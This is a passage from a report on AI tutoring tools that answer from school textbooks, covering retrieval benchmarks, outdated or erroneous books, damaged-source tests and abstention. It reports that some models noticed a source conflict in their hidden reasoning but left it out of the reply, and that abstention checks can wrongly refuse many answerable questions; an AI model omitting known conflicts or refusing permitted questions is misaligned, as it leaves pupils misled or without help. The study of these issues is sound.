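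| Llama 3 8B | 90.3 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 81.3 | 70.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 90.1 |
| o1-preview | 95.1 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 91.7 |

The better models had little trouble linking two facts from the passage, even when the facts were far apart. Combining the passage with knowledge from training was much harder. Implicit questions, which require this, make up about a third of the test but account for two thirds of GPT-4o's errors. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 34% on distant implicit questions, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options.

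These scores don't show why a model answered incorrectly. A model that answers "Marie Curie" may have ignored the altered passage, while one that names another chemist may have accepted thorium but failed to recall who discovered it. Zheng and colleagues do not report which wrong options the models chose.

They suggest that stronger models may rely too much on what they learned in training, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored slightly below the older GPT-3.5 on simple direct questions. The evidence is thin. GPT-4o answered 561 of the 610 questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 answered 19 fewer correctly than GPT-3.5, but the strongest models in the test, including o1-preview, did better than GPT-3.5.

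The instructions had a clearer effect. For all the scores in the table, the prompt told the model to find the relevant sentence before answering. When the researchers asked for an answer directly, GPT-4o scored 80.4% instead of 87.1%. A school supplier could add this step cheaply.

### Where the fall in accuracy comes from

In practice, a tool has to find the right passage before it can answer from it. In the search test, keyword search with BM25 put the right passage first for 82.7% of questions. Ada-002, an older OpenAI embedding model that searches by meaning, did so for 79.2%. A hybrid that took the top six results from Ada-002 and reordered them with BM25 reached 84.4%. All three methods put the right passage in the top five for 95 to 96% of questions. An embedding model with extra training on the test's own passages did best, putting the right passage first for 88.0% of questions, but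 a school shouldn't expect the same gain on a book the model hasn't seen.

Zheng and colleagues then built four complete tools and ran each on the original and the altered textbooks. The last column of the table is the product of two of their published results: how often the search put the right passage first, and how often the model answered correctly when it had that passage.

| Tool | Original books (%) | Altered books (%) | Fall (points) | Product of search and answer rates (%) |
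|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with Ada-002 | 87.5 | 62.6 | 24.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 8B with hybrid search | 88.5 | 66.0 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o with Ada-002 | 96.6 | 69.7 | 26.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o with hybrid search | 97.1 | 73.7 | 23.4 | 73.5 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the models' difficulty in combining the textbook with trained-in knowledge. The last column, which is not in their paper, points to a different main cause. For GPT-4o with Ada-002, the calculation is

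0.7923 × 0.8709 = 0.690

or 69.0%, and the tool actually scored 69.65%. The other three products are also within about one point of the measured scores.

The product assumes that the tool scores nothing when the search misses the right passage. This makes sense for altered books, because without the passage the model relies on its training and gives the true answer, which the test marks wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many passages each complete tool passed to its model, but the close match suggests just one. If GPT-4o had received five passages from Ada-002, the same calculation would predict about 83%, far above the measured score.

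GPT-4o scored 87.1% on the altered books when it always had the right passage, and 69.7% when it relied on Ada-002 to find it. Missed passages therefore accounted for about 17 points of the 27-point fall, and the other 10 or so came from errors GPT-4o made despite having the right passage. Across the four tools, missed passages account for between 52 and 65% of the fall. These shares are approximate because the two causes interact. Subtracting them in the opposite order gives missed passages an even larger share.

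The same search failures did little damage with the original books. GPT-4o with Ada-002 scored 96.6% on them, although the search put the right passage first for only about 79% of questions. Even if GPT-4o answered every question correctly when it had the passage, it must have got at least five sixths of the others right without it, using knowledge from its training. A supplier who tests a tool only on facts the model already knows could easily conclude that the search works well, and discover the problem when a new edition changes a fact.

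Part of the fall is also fairly easy to avoid. A tool that passes five passages to the model would include the right one for about 95% of questions. If the extra passages didn't distract the model, GPT-4o's fall would be about half as large.

Accuracy would fall by far less than 22 to 27 points in everyday use, since every question in KnowShiftQA depends on an altered fact. If 2% of pupils' questions concerned a fact that had changed, a 27-point fall on those questions would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentage, but it is probably small for algebra and larger for geography or current politics.

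### Three search methods on the same books

Jain and colleagues provide further evidence that search is the weak point. They tested vector search, local graph search and global graph search on the altered textbooks, with GPT-4.1-mini writing all the answers. Every prompt described the textbook as "the AUTHORITATIVE and CORRECT source of information" and told the model to trust it over its training. The graph software's standard instructions allowed the model to add real-world knowledge, so the researchers removed those lines.

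They varied how much text the tools had to search. The shortest version contained only the passage with the answer, about 315 words. The medium version had 30 passages, or about 9,500 words, and the longest had the whole textbook. All three methods scored highly on the short and medium versions, where vector search generally did best. Local graph search led on the three longest books (146,000 to 258,000 words each), but only when the tools had to search the whole book.

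The same model with the same instructions therefore did well when the right passage was easy to find. It's less certain that length explains why graph search did better on some books. There were only five books, each on a different subject, so the advantage could also come from the subjects of those books (biology, geography and history). The researchers also didn't run the test without the instruction to trust the textbook, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

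Graph search was slow here too, taking 18 minutes on average to index a textbook, compared with 6 seconds for vector search. A school has to index each edition only once, but pupils also wait longer for every answer with graph search.

Jain and colleagues also had a small model choose a suitable method for each question, based on the question and the length of the text. This modestly improved accuracy on the altered textbooks. The model's instructions included using local graph search for multiple-choice questions on texts of more than 25,000 words. The researchers based these instructions on their results from the same questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

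### Do current models follow the text they receive?

The models tested in KnowShiftQA all date from 2024 or earlier. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gave each model a one-sentence document with a false answer to a simple factual question, such as who directed a particular film. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

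A line in a tool's instructions can determine which source the tool follows, and pupils and teachers usually don't see it. A school could reasonably ask its supplier what that line is.

The order of the conversation also matters. With no instruction about which source to prefer, GPT-5.5 followed the false document 98% of the time. When it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it followed the document 84% of the time, and 71% for the best-known facts. A tutor that first answers "China" from its training, and searches the textbook only when the pupil objects, may be less likely to switch to "India", so it seems safer to search before the first answer.

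These questions were much simpler than the ones in KnowShiftQA, and each document was a single sentence. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases it had no correct knowledge to override.

Models followed longer passages less reliably. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions, with instructions to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with what the model had learned. In one implausible passage, a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A textbook is unlikely to contain anything so absurd, so accuracy probably drops less when the passage contains a real update.

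The opposite instruction was unreliable too. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge and 34% with a plausible passage that contradicted it. Many of the questions had more than one acceptable answer, so the low score doesn't simply mean that the model believed falsehoods. But it suggests that telling a model to rely on its own knowledge may not be enough to protect pupils from a convincing mistake in the textbook.

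The hardest task in KnowShiftQA, combining a supplied fact with knowledge from training, was still difficult for GPT-5 (Thinking), OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked it yes-or-no questions about causes. One prompt stated that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. Accuracy was 90% or more when the premise agreed with the model's training, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it. These questions are very different from those in a geography lesson, though, and it might be sensible for a model not to accept such bizarre premises readily.

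Trained-in knowledge may also affect how well a model reasons about a text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects with invented ones. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, got worse at reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, by up to 15.7% on some types of question. Their wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts. The models seem to reason less well about unfamiliar material, even when they don't fall back on what they remember. Some of the errors in KnowShiftQA may have the same cause. If so, a real update such as India overtaking China should cause fewer problems than an invented fact such as pressure-loving halophiles, because most of the surrounding text stays familiar.

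*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 write-up of a conference talk, reports that supplied text changes models' answers least when a fact varies over time or people dispute it. It describes this pattern as stronger and more consistent than the effect of how well known the fact is. Facts that vary over time are also the ones a new edition is most likely to change, which is one reason to expect real updates to be harder.

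A current model that is given the right page and clearly told to use it will probably give the book's answer to a simple question. It is less clear how it would do on implicit questions, and none of these newer studies used school textbooks.

### A high score means agreement with the book

KnowShiftQA measures whether answers match the textbook, not whether they are true, so many of the answers that lowered GPT-4o's score by 27 points were probably true. A model that answers from its own knowledge instead of the textbook would mislead pupils if that knowledge were out of date, but would protect them if the textbook were out of date.

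If a supplier tunes a tool to score as high as possible, the tool will also repeat the book's mistakes. A school may want this, but it should decide whether it does before using the score to choose a tool.

### The case for following the book

Zheng and colleagues argue that a school tool should give the textbook's answer. If a model is told to answer from the textbook, they regard a different answer as a failure to follow instructions, though they acknowledge that sticking to generally accepted facts could seem honest.

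There are good practical reasons for the tool to follow the textbook. A pupil who revises with it needs the answer that will earn marks in the exam, and a class is easier to teach if everyone has learned the same explanation. Someone has also approved the book, but not the answers the model would give in its place.

The book may also simply be more likely to be right. Suppose the book is wrong about a fraction b of the relevant facts and the model about a fraction m, and that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the book is

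m × (1 − b) / (m × (1 − b) + b × (1 − m))

Suppose a recent textbook is wrong about 1% of the facts and a model is wrong about 5%. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the book 84% of the time. If an old textbook is wrong about 5% and the model about 1%, the book is right only 16% of the time. These invented percentages show how much the best policy depends on the age of the book and the quality of the model. A rule that made sense for a weak model in 2023 may be a poor one for a strong model in 2026, particularly if the school hasn't bought new books since.

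### The case for the best current knowledge

A pupil who asks which country has the largest population presumably wants the current answer, not the one in a textbook printed in 2021. If the model has reliable evidence that the answer is India, but the tool still answers "China" from the textbook, it teaches something its makers could have known was false. The pupil may then see the correct answer in the news and start to doubt the tool's correct answers on other subjects.

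This argument applies only when a fact has changed or the book contains a mistake. For a ten-year-old learning about solids, liquids and gases, an answer that includes plasma is fuller but doesn't correct a mistake. There is also no single correct number of continents. A tool told to give the best current knowledge would often give answers that are more advanced than the course or less in line with local teaching, without being more correct.

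Without dates attached to its facts, the model cannot reliably determine whether its information is newer than the textbook's. Labeling the textbook with its edition helps. A web search also helps, but the tool then no longer answers only from material the school has approved.

### Telling the pupil about the difference

The tool could also give both answers. It might reply that India has had the largest population since April 2023, but that the class textbook, from 2021, still lists China. This adds one sentence to the reply. The pupil learns the true answer and can ask the teacher before the exam which one to write.

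Current models don't reliably point out such disagreements on their own. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models with documents that contradicted facts the models had already gotten right. The documents covered psychology, economics and health, and the researchers also used two older sets of conflicting texts. Only about a third of the multiple-choice answers mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their original answer, so when a model adopted a false claim, it usually gave no warning.

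Gemini and the two open models often identified the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply. Chat apps usually hide the reasoning, which is the model's working text, so a pupil would usually see only the reply.

Plausible errors were the least likely to produce a warning. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents in writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Mistakes in a published textbook are usually plausible, so models are likely to repeat them without comment.

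The models weren't told to look for conflicts, but a school tool could easily include that instruction. The study didn't test how much it would help. It might also increase false alarms, since the models sometimes reported a conflict when the document was correct. Too many warnings would confuse younger pupils, and older ones would learn to ignore them.

The best policy probably depends on why the answers differ. For a definition, a method or a simplified explanation, the tool should normally use the course's version. For a fact that has changed, such as which country has the most people, it seems better to give the current answer and mention the textbook's, as long as the tool has a dated source and isn't relying only on the model's training. The teacher or exam board still has to decide whether "China" or "India" earns the mark. For a local convention such as the number of continents, the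 course's answer is enough, perhaps with a note for older pupils that other countries count differently.

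## What happens when the textbook is outdated or wrong?

Whether a textbook improves an AI tool's answers depends largely on whether the book is newer than the model's training text.

### Three dates behind every answer

For a fact that can change, three dates matter: when the fact last changed, when the book came out, and when the model's training text ends. The answer to the population question changed in April 2023. The table shows the answer a pupil gets with each combination of old or new book and old or new model, assuming the tool finds the right page and the model answers from it.

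| Book | Model's training text ends | Answer without the book | Answer from the book | Effect of using the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | China | China | None, both are outdated |
| 2021 | 2025 | India | China | Makes a right answer wrong |
| 2024 | 2022 | China | India | Makes a wrong answer right |
| 2024 | 2025 | India | India | None, but the pupil gets a page to check |

If F is the date the fact changed, B the date of the book and M the end of the model's training text, the book makes the answer worse when

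B < F < M

and better when

M < F < B

A school can end up in the harmful case without changing anything. Suppose it loads the 2021 edition into a tool whose model dates from 2022. The tool answers "China" with or without the book. When the supplier upgrades to a model from 2025, the new model has learned the right answer, but the tool still answers "China" because of the book. Suppliers replace models far more often than schools replace books, so the book tends to fall further behind the model. If 1% of a book's facts changed each year, a book six years older than the model's training text would be outdated on about 6% of them (1 − 0.99^6). The 1% is a made-up figure for illustration, and the rate for algebra would be much lower.

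A textbook's facts can also be older than the year on its cover, because authors finish writing well before a book goes on sale. The date when someone last checked the facts is more useful. For example, a geography book from late 2023 may have gone to the printer before India overtook China in population.

### How old are school textbooks?

Horizon Research's *Instructional Resources* (2018) has the most detailed American figures. They come from a national survey that asked teachers who relied substantially on a published textbook when it had come out. In science, 45% of elementary classes, 51% of middle-school classes and 43% of high-school classes had a book from 2009 or earlier. Only about one in ten science classes had one from the previous three years. Maths books were newer, with 13 to 29% from 2009 or earlier, although school maths changes much less than science. These figures may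 well have improved since 2018, as schools have bought more digital materials.

In 2006, Education Week reported on a Chicago Tribune investigation that found 22% of the Illinois districts surveyed had textbooks at least 15 years old. One book on contemporary history ended midway through Ronald Reagan's presidency, and an elementary science book left out more than 40 of Jupiter's moons.

Official purchasing cycles also delay textbook updates. Idaho Department of Education's *Adoption Schedule* (2025) sets a six-year cycle. The state reviewed science materials in 2024 and 2025, and the publishers' contracts run until December 2031, when the science standards behind the books will be about ten years old. New Mexico's contracts also last six years, with science periods from 2019 to 2024 and from 2025 to 2030, according to New Mexico Public Education Department's *Instructional Material Adoption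 Cycle* (2023). Because a contract governs what schools buy, a book may stay in classrooms after the contract ends.

In the Philippines the delays were longer. The Senate of the Philippines cites a national education commission's finding that the government had procured only 27 textbooks for Grades 1 to 10 since 2012. Only Grades 5 and 6 received complete sets between 2012 and 2023, according to GMA News' *DepEd posts 289% jump in textbook procurement, ending decades-long slowdown* (2025). Campued's *DepEd dismantles textbook bottlenecks with 100% title procurement* reports that the education department has now obtained all 105 titles it sought. Buying so many books at once gives a country an up-to-date collection, but the books will also become outdated at about the same time.

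Some evidence indicates that classroom materials change faster than these cycles suggest. RAND found that 40 to 50% of American teachers used a new instructional material in any given school year between 2019 and 2024. But a material that is new to a teacher may not be recent, and teachers often keep using old materials alongside new ones. *Why Most Teachers Mix and Match Curricula* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that the average teacher uses two core curricula and five supplementary resources. If a school loaded all seven into a tool, their publication dates would probably differ.

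### Errors in approved books

A book can also be wrong from the day it is printed. A recent example is Bluebonnet Learning, a reading and maths programme that the Texas Education Agency developed and the State Board of Education approved in November 2024. In February 2026 the board approved about 4,200 changes to it (The Texas Tribune, 2026). At about the same time, four other publishers asked for a total of 16 corrections.

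The figure of 4,200 greatly overstates the number of false statements. Some changes were improvements that teachers suggested, and others dealt with copyright, formatting or typing mistakes. However, Pearson (2026), in *State Board of Education approves over 4,200 updates and fixes*, lists factual errors among the problems, and a later report in The Texas Tribune (2026) mentions incorrect answer keys. Neither gives the number of factual errors.

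Incorrect answer keys are a particular danger for AI tutors. If one of the teachers' solutions in GPT Tutor's instructions had been wrong, the tutor could have told pupils their correct work was wrong, and would probably have done so every time that problem came up.

The Texas Education Agency's *State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026) requires approved materials to be free from factual error, which it defines as a verified error of fact or any error that would interfere with learning. But teachers and officials found hundreds of errors in Bluebonnet only after the material had reached classrooms, according to WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026). By then, districts with about 400,000 pupils had said they were using at least part of the reading curriculum.

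### Do corrections reach the tool?

Corrections can take months to reach pupils. In Texas, a publisher that wants to change an approved book must submit the change, the state must post it publicly for at least 30 days, and the board must approve it. A new edition needs at least 60 days. These steps stop publishers from altering approved content unnoticed, but they leave known errors in place for longer. Board members knew about Bluebonnet's errors in January 2026 and approved the changes on 25 February. The agency then planned to update the online version within 30 days and begin replacing the printed books. The Texas Tribune put the cost of printing, shipping and disposal at up to $8.4 million, or just under $5 for each pupil in the affected schools.

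An AI tool may have its own copy of the textbook, which none of these steps would correct. The Texas rules require a publisher's alternative formats to include the same corrections as the original, but they don't mention copies that a school or supplier has loaded into an AI tool. If the supplier copied the files in August 2025, the tool would keep answering from the uncorrected text until someone loaded the corrected files. There seems to be no published evidence on how often this happens.

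*Mixed Marks for Classroom Resources* (Seaman and Seaman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,137 American teachers, 81% of whom required a textbook. Of those, 60% said their pupils had both print and digital versions. If an error is corrected only in the digital version, a pupil could find one answer on paper and another online, and the AI tool's answer might match either.

### How much harm does a wrong source do?

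Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured in October 2026 how models cope with damaged sources. They used 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects from school to professional level. For each question in the full test, they had a language model write a short reference article containing the answer, and then 12 damaged versions of it. There were four kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity:

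- A false fact replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one.
- A contradiction leaves the right answer in place but adds a statement that a different answer is correct.
- A number error drops, adds or swaps digits.
- Irrelevant text adds a few sentences on another topic.

Five models answered all 700 questions under 15 conditions: 12 combinations of damage type and severity, undamaged articles only, no articles, and a mixture of everything. The prompt did not tell the models to distrust the articles or look for inconsistencies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

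| Articles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Undamaged | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| False fact | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Number error | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
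| Mixture | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

False facts in the articles lowered accuracy the most overall. All five models scored lower with them than with no articles, and the two weakest scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each model's accuracy varied by three points or less depending on how blatant the falsehood was. Irrelevant text lowered most models' accuracy by only about a point.

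The five models scored almost the same when given undamaged articles. When the articles contained false facts, Opus 4.6 scored 45 points higher than Qwen3-32B, although Qwen had done better without any articles. A supplier's accuracy figure measured with clean, up-to-date sources is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the tool will answer from an old textbook. Opus 4.6 was the newest of the five, so newer models may be less easily misled by false sources, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

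The result for number errors is less reassuring than it looks. The damaged article still gave the letter of the correct option, so a model could choose the right letter and ignore the wrong figure. A pupil who asks for India's population gives the tool no options to choose from, so if the textbook has lost a digit, the tool may well answer 142 million instead of 1,429 million.

In one way the test was harsher than a classroom, because the articles answered the exact question, which made them very easy to follow, right or wrong. But Yang and colleagues used invented false facts to stand in for outdated content. A model's training text contains decades of support for "China has the largest population" and none for an invented falsehood, so a model could be more likely to follow an outdated passage than an invented one.

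The results also give a rough idea of how bad a book has to be before a tool does better without it. If a model's accuracy is a without the book, c with sound passages and d with false ones, the book does more harm than good once the share of questions with false passages exceeds

(c − a) / (c − d)

This limit is (100 − 83.1) / (100 − 29.9), or 24%, for Qwen3-32B and 84% for Opus 4.6. Few textbooks can be wrong that often, but the limit falls as the book adds less to the model's accuracy. If a model answered 95% of a course's questions correctly without the book, 98% with correct passages and 30% with false ones, a book that was wrong on more than about 4% of the questions would make the model less accurate.

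Models did better when given several versions. About 79% of the articles retrieved from the mixture were damaged, yet accuracy was 75–95%. Half of the damaged versions still contained the right answer without contradicting it, so the models often had it available. But Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the mixture than with no articles, so leaving old editions in the corpus alongside new ones is not safe.

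### Facts that change more than once

A corpus of only current facts causes a different problem. For *RAG or Learning?*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected 513 dated facts from Wikipedia covering January 2024 to October 2025. Many had changed several times. The title of the world's richest person, for example, passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. The training text for all three models in the study ended before 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o.

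| What the question needs | GPT-4o alone | With ordinary retrieval | With time-aware retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from before 2024 | 61.3 | 9.9 | 64.0 |
| One fact from 2024–25 | 14.8 | 86.7 | 96.3 |
| Several dates for the same subject | 3.2 | 50.5 | 66.5 |
| Several dates and several subjects | 5.1 | 25.4 | 71.2 |

Ordinary retrieval worked well for a single recent fact. It did much worse when the answer required several facts in the right order, partly because each search returned only four facts.

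Accuracy on older facts fell from 61.3% to 9.9% because the corpus contained nothing from before 2024 and the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts. For example, when GPT-4o was asked who was the richest person in March 2014, it received facts about 2024 and 2025. A school could cause the same failure by updating its geography book. A pupil who asks which country had the largest population in 1990 needs the answer "China", but a tool limited to a page of current populations may answer "India".

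Liu and colleagues also tried changing the models themselves. Extra training on the new facts raised the score of Llama 3.1, a small open model, from 11% to 71% on questions about a single recent fact, but lowered its score on questions about older facts from 46% to 35%. Another method, which edits individual facts inside the model, overwrote earlier values with later ones. As a result, the model answered "Elon Musk" for five different dates in 2024 and was right for only two.

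Their time-aware method, Chronos, leaves the model unchanged. It first has the model pick out the people or things in the question and the period it concerns. The search then gives each dated fact a score that combines similarity in meaning with closeness in time:

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−d / 180)

where d is the number of days between the fact's date and the period in the question, and is 0 if the fact falls within it. The number 180 controls how quickly a fact loses points as it gets further away.

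Suppose a pupil asks which country had the largest population in June 2023. The outdated passage about China has a similarity of 0.90 and is dated 900 days earlier, so it scores 0.675 for similarity plus 0.002 for recency, a total of 0.677. The passage about India has a similarity of 0.80 but is dated 60 days earlier, so it scores 0.600 + 0.179 = 0.779 and ranks first.

Chronos then arranges the retrieved facts on a timeline. It has the model add relevant older facts from its training, searches again to fill any gaps, and links facts about the same person or thing. The model answers from this timeline.

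The timeline is probably more useful to schools than the scoring formula. If the pupil asks the same question about December 2026, the passage about India is about 1,300 days old and gets almost no points for time, so the China passage ranks first again. The 180-day setting suits news, but a textbook fact can stay true for decades. If the search returns both passages, the timeline lists China until April 2023 and India from then on, so it contains the answer for any date.

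GPT-4o recovered its accuracy on older facts almost entirely by using knowledge from its training. When the researchers removed the step in which the model adds older facts, its score on those questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. A tool limited strictly to a school's current textbook can't use this knowledge, so its corpus has to include older facts as well. These percentages are a poor guide to how a current tutor would perform, because all three models are now old and news about billionaires and company directors differs from school course material.

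### Tests that reward opposite behaviour

Researchers disagree about how an AI tool should handle a wrong textbook. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust model as one that keeps a correct answer whatever documents the search returns. If the model can't answer correctly without documents, it should use a correct document or say that the information is missing. KnowShiftQA, the test built on altered textbooks, instead gives a point for following the book even when the book is false.

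On the question about night-vision goggles, a model that knows the true answer, infrared, must keep it to satisfy the RARE definition and abandon it to score on KnowShiftQA. No model can do both. (The RARE test itself never plants a false answer. It deletes the answer from a document, rewords the document or uses ordinary search results, so its published scores reveal little about how models treat a false textbook.)

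Both definitions are reasonable for the situations they were designed for, but no fixed rule works for every combination of book and model. "Follow the book" gives the right answer when the book is from 2024 and the model from 2022, but the wrong one when the book is from 2021 and the model from 2025. "Keep what you know" does the reverse. The RARE definition avoids this problem by requiring the model to keep only correct answers, but a model can't always identify which of its answers are correct.

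If the tool has the edition of the book and a dated record of the change, it can settle this kind of disagreement in both cases by choosing the later information. Dates don't help with a misprint, because a brand-new book with a wrong answer key would still be the latest source. The tool could catch that mistake only by checking a second source that is recent and independent of the book.

### Keeping the corpus up to date

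Edition labels help only if the tool uses them. RAGSTRESS labelled every article by subject, kind of damage and severity, and created most of its test conditions by filtering on these labels. A school tool could filter the same way to search only passages currently in force. The labels should record when someone last checked the facts, as well as when the book came out.

Most of a textbook doesn't need regular checking, but populations, heads of government, laws and records do. Someone can mark these passages with an expiry date, after which the tool should look for a newer source or present the fact as true at the time of the last check. If a fact has a probability r of changing in any year, the probability that it has changed within t years of the last check is

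1 − (1 − r)^t

To keep the chance that a fact is outdated below 5%, a fact with a 2% chance of changing each year needs to be checked about every two and a half years. One with a 25% chance, such as the name of the prime minister in some countries, needs to be checked about every two months.

When a new passage replaces an old one, searches about the present should no longer return the old one. Deleting it would cause the problem that Liu and colleagues found with questions about the past, unless the new edition also covers the history. Keeping the old fact with a start and end date is safer.

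A school can't wait months for the publisher to fix a wrong answer key, but it may not want to alter an approved text either. It can write a separate corrected passage and hide the faulty one from the search, which is less likely to confuse the model than adding a note below the error. A note would leave two incompatible answers in the same passage, much like the contradictions in RAGSTRESS, where accuracy fell to between 32 and 89%.

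After each update, the school or supplier should retest the tool with a fixed set of questions. Some should cover facts that have just changed, to check that the new passages reach the model, and others should ask about earlier dates, to check that the update hasn't damaged answers about the past. The set should also cover some unchanged facts, because new passages can push old ones down the search results. The test should be repeated when the model changes, even if the books stay the same, because a new model's answers may contradict passages in a 2021 textbook that the old model's answers agreed with.

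## How can wrong answers be caught before students rely on them?

Up-to-date books and regular retesting prevent some errors, but a tool that answers thousands of questions a week will still get some of them wrong. Its makers can try to stop those errors before the model writes anything, while it writes, or before the pupil sees the reply. After that, the pupil, the teacher and whoever reviews the conversations have to catch them. Most of these checks do little about an outdated answer such as "China".

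### Declining to answer

A tool can decline to answer when the passages it finds don't support an answer. Researchers call this abstention. Language models rarely do this unprompted because their training rewards guessing, as Wineburg and Ziv explain in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (2025).

A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong answer costs h, and declining is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × h, which is above zero when

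p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong answer does no harm, an AI tool should always guess. If a school thinks a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the tool should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. That chance can't be measured directly for each answer, so the tool needs an estimate of it.

TeachMateGPT, the Bangladeshi tool that writes test questions for teachers, uses the share of the requested concepts that the retrieved passages cover:

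coverage = concepts found in the passages / concepts in the request

If a teacher asks for a question about India, China, birth rates and death rates, and the passages leave out death rates, they cover three of the four topics, so coverage is 3/4. If coverage is below a set threshold, the tool doesn't write a question and instead asks the teacher for a more specific request.

Faria and colleagues tested this on 16 science requests, and the tool withheld its output for two (12.5%). With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. When the tool searched by meaning alone, it withheld output for five of the same 16. The textbook was the same, so at least some of the extra refusals came from the search and not from gaps in the book.

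Faria and colleagues did not measure how many refusals were mistakes. They acknowledge that the check can reject useful passages when the request uses a synonym or the text conversion has garbled a word. Pupils probably stray from the textbook's wording more than teachers do, so a version for pupils might refuse more often.

Mistaken refusals can easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose pupils ask 1,000 questions and the textbook covers 900 of them. If the tool wrongly refuses 10% of the covered questions and rightly refuses 80% of the others, it makes 90 mistaken refusals and 80 justified ones. A pupil who gets a refusal may ask ChatGPT instead, since most teenagers who find an AI tool blocked at school switch to their own device. Including the nearest relevant page in the refusal, or offering to pass the question to the teacher, probably helps.

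To test properly whether a tool refuses when it should, a supplier needs questions that the book can't answer. *NCTB-QA* (Eyasir, Ahmed and Ibrahim, 2026) provides a set of 87,805 questions from 50 Bangladeshi school textbooks for grades 1 to 10, each with a passage. For 43% of the questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer but does contain something of the right type. For example, a question might be about when China's population began to fall, while the passage gives the date when India overtook China. A tool that refused every question would be right 43% of the time on this set, so a supplier should report wrong answers and wrong refusals separately.

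A system that declines to answer when its textbooks don't cover a question can still repeat errors in those textbooks. Suppose a pupil asks which country has the largest population. A 2021 textbook covers "country", "largest" and "population", so the question passes the check and the system answers "China", although India has since overtaken it.

### Sending calculations to a calculator

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal found that Khanmigo regularly struggled with basic arithmetic (Schwartz, 2024, *AI Gets Math Wrong Sometimes. How Teachers Deal With Its Shortcomings*). Khan Academy responded by sending numerical problems to a calculator instead of letting the model predict the digits. Pupils sometimes saw the message "doing math" while the calculator ran (Khan Academy, *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*).

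*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version of Khanmigo handles a message during a maths exercise. Software first screens the message for unsuitable content. The Math Agent, which combines a language model with software for calculations and exact algebra, then checks the pupil's maths. The tutor receives the result and writes its reply.

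Suppose a pupil claims that x = 4 solves 3x + 5 = 20. The agent can substitute 4, get 17 instead of 20, and report the mismatch to the tutor. The tutor can then ask the pupil to work out 3 × 4 + 5.

Exact algebra software can also recognize a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* (2024), the reporter gave Khanmigo a correct answer to a problem with negative exponents, but it marked the answer wrong and accepted it only after the reporter had typed it three times. Algebra software can show that x⁻² equals 1/x² by subtracting one from the other and getting zero.

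A calculator doesn't check whether the model has chosen the right calculation. If a shirt costs £20 after a 20% discount, the original price was 20 / 0.8 = £25. A model that instead adds 20% to the sale price will send 20 × 1.2 to the calculator and get £24, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

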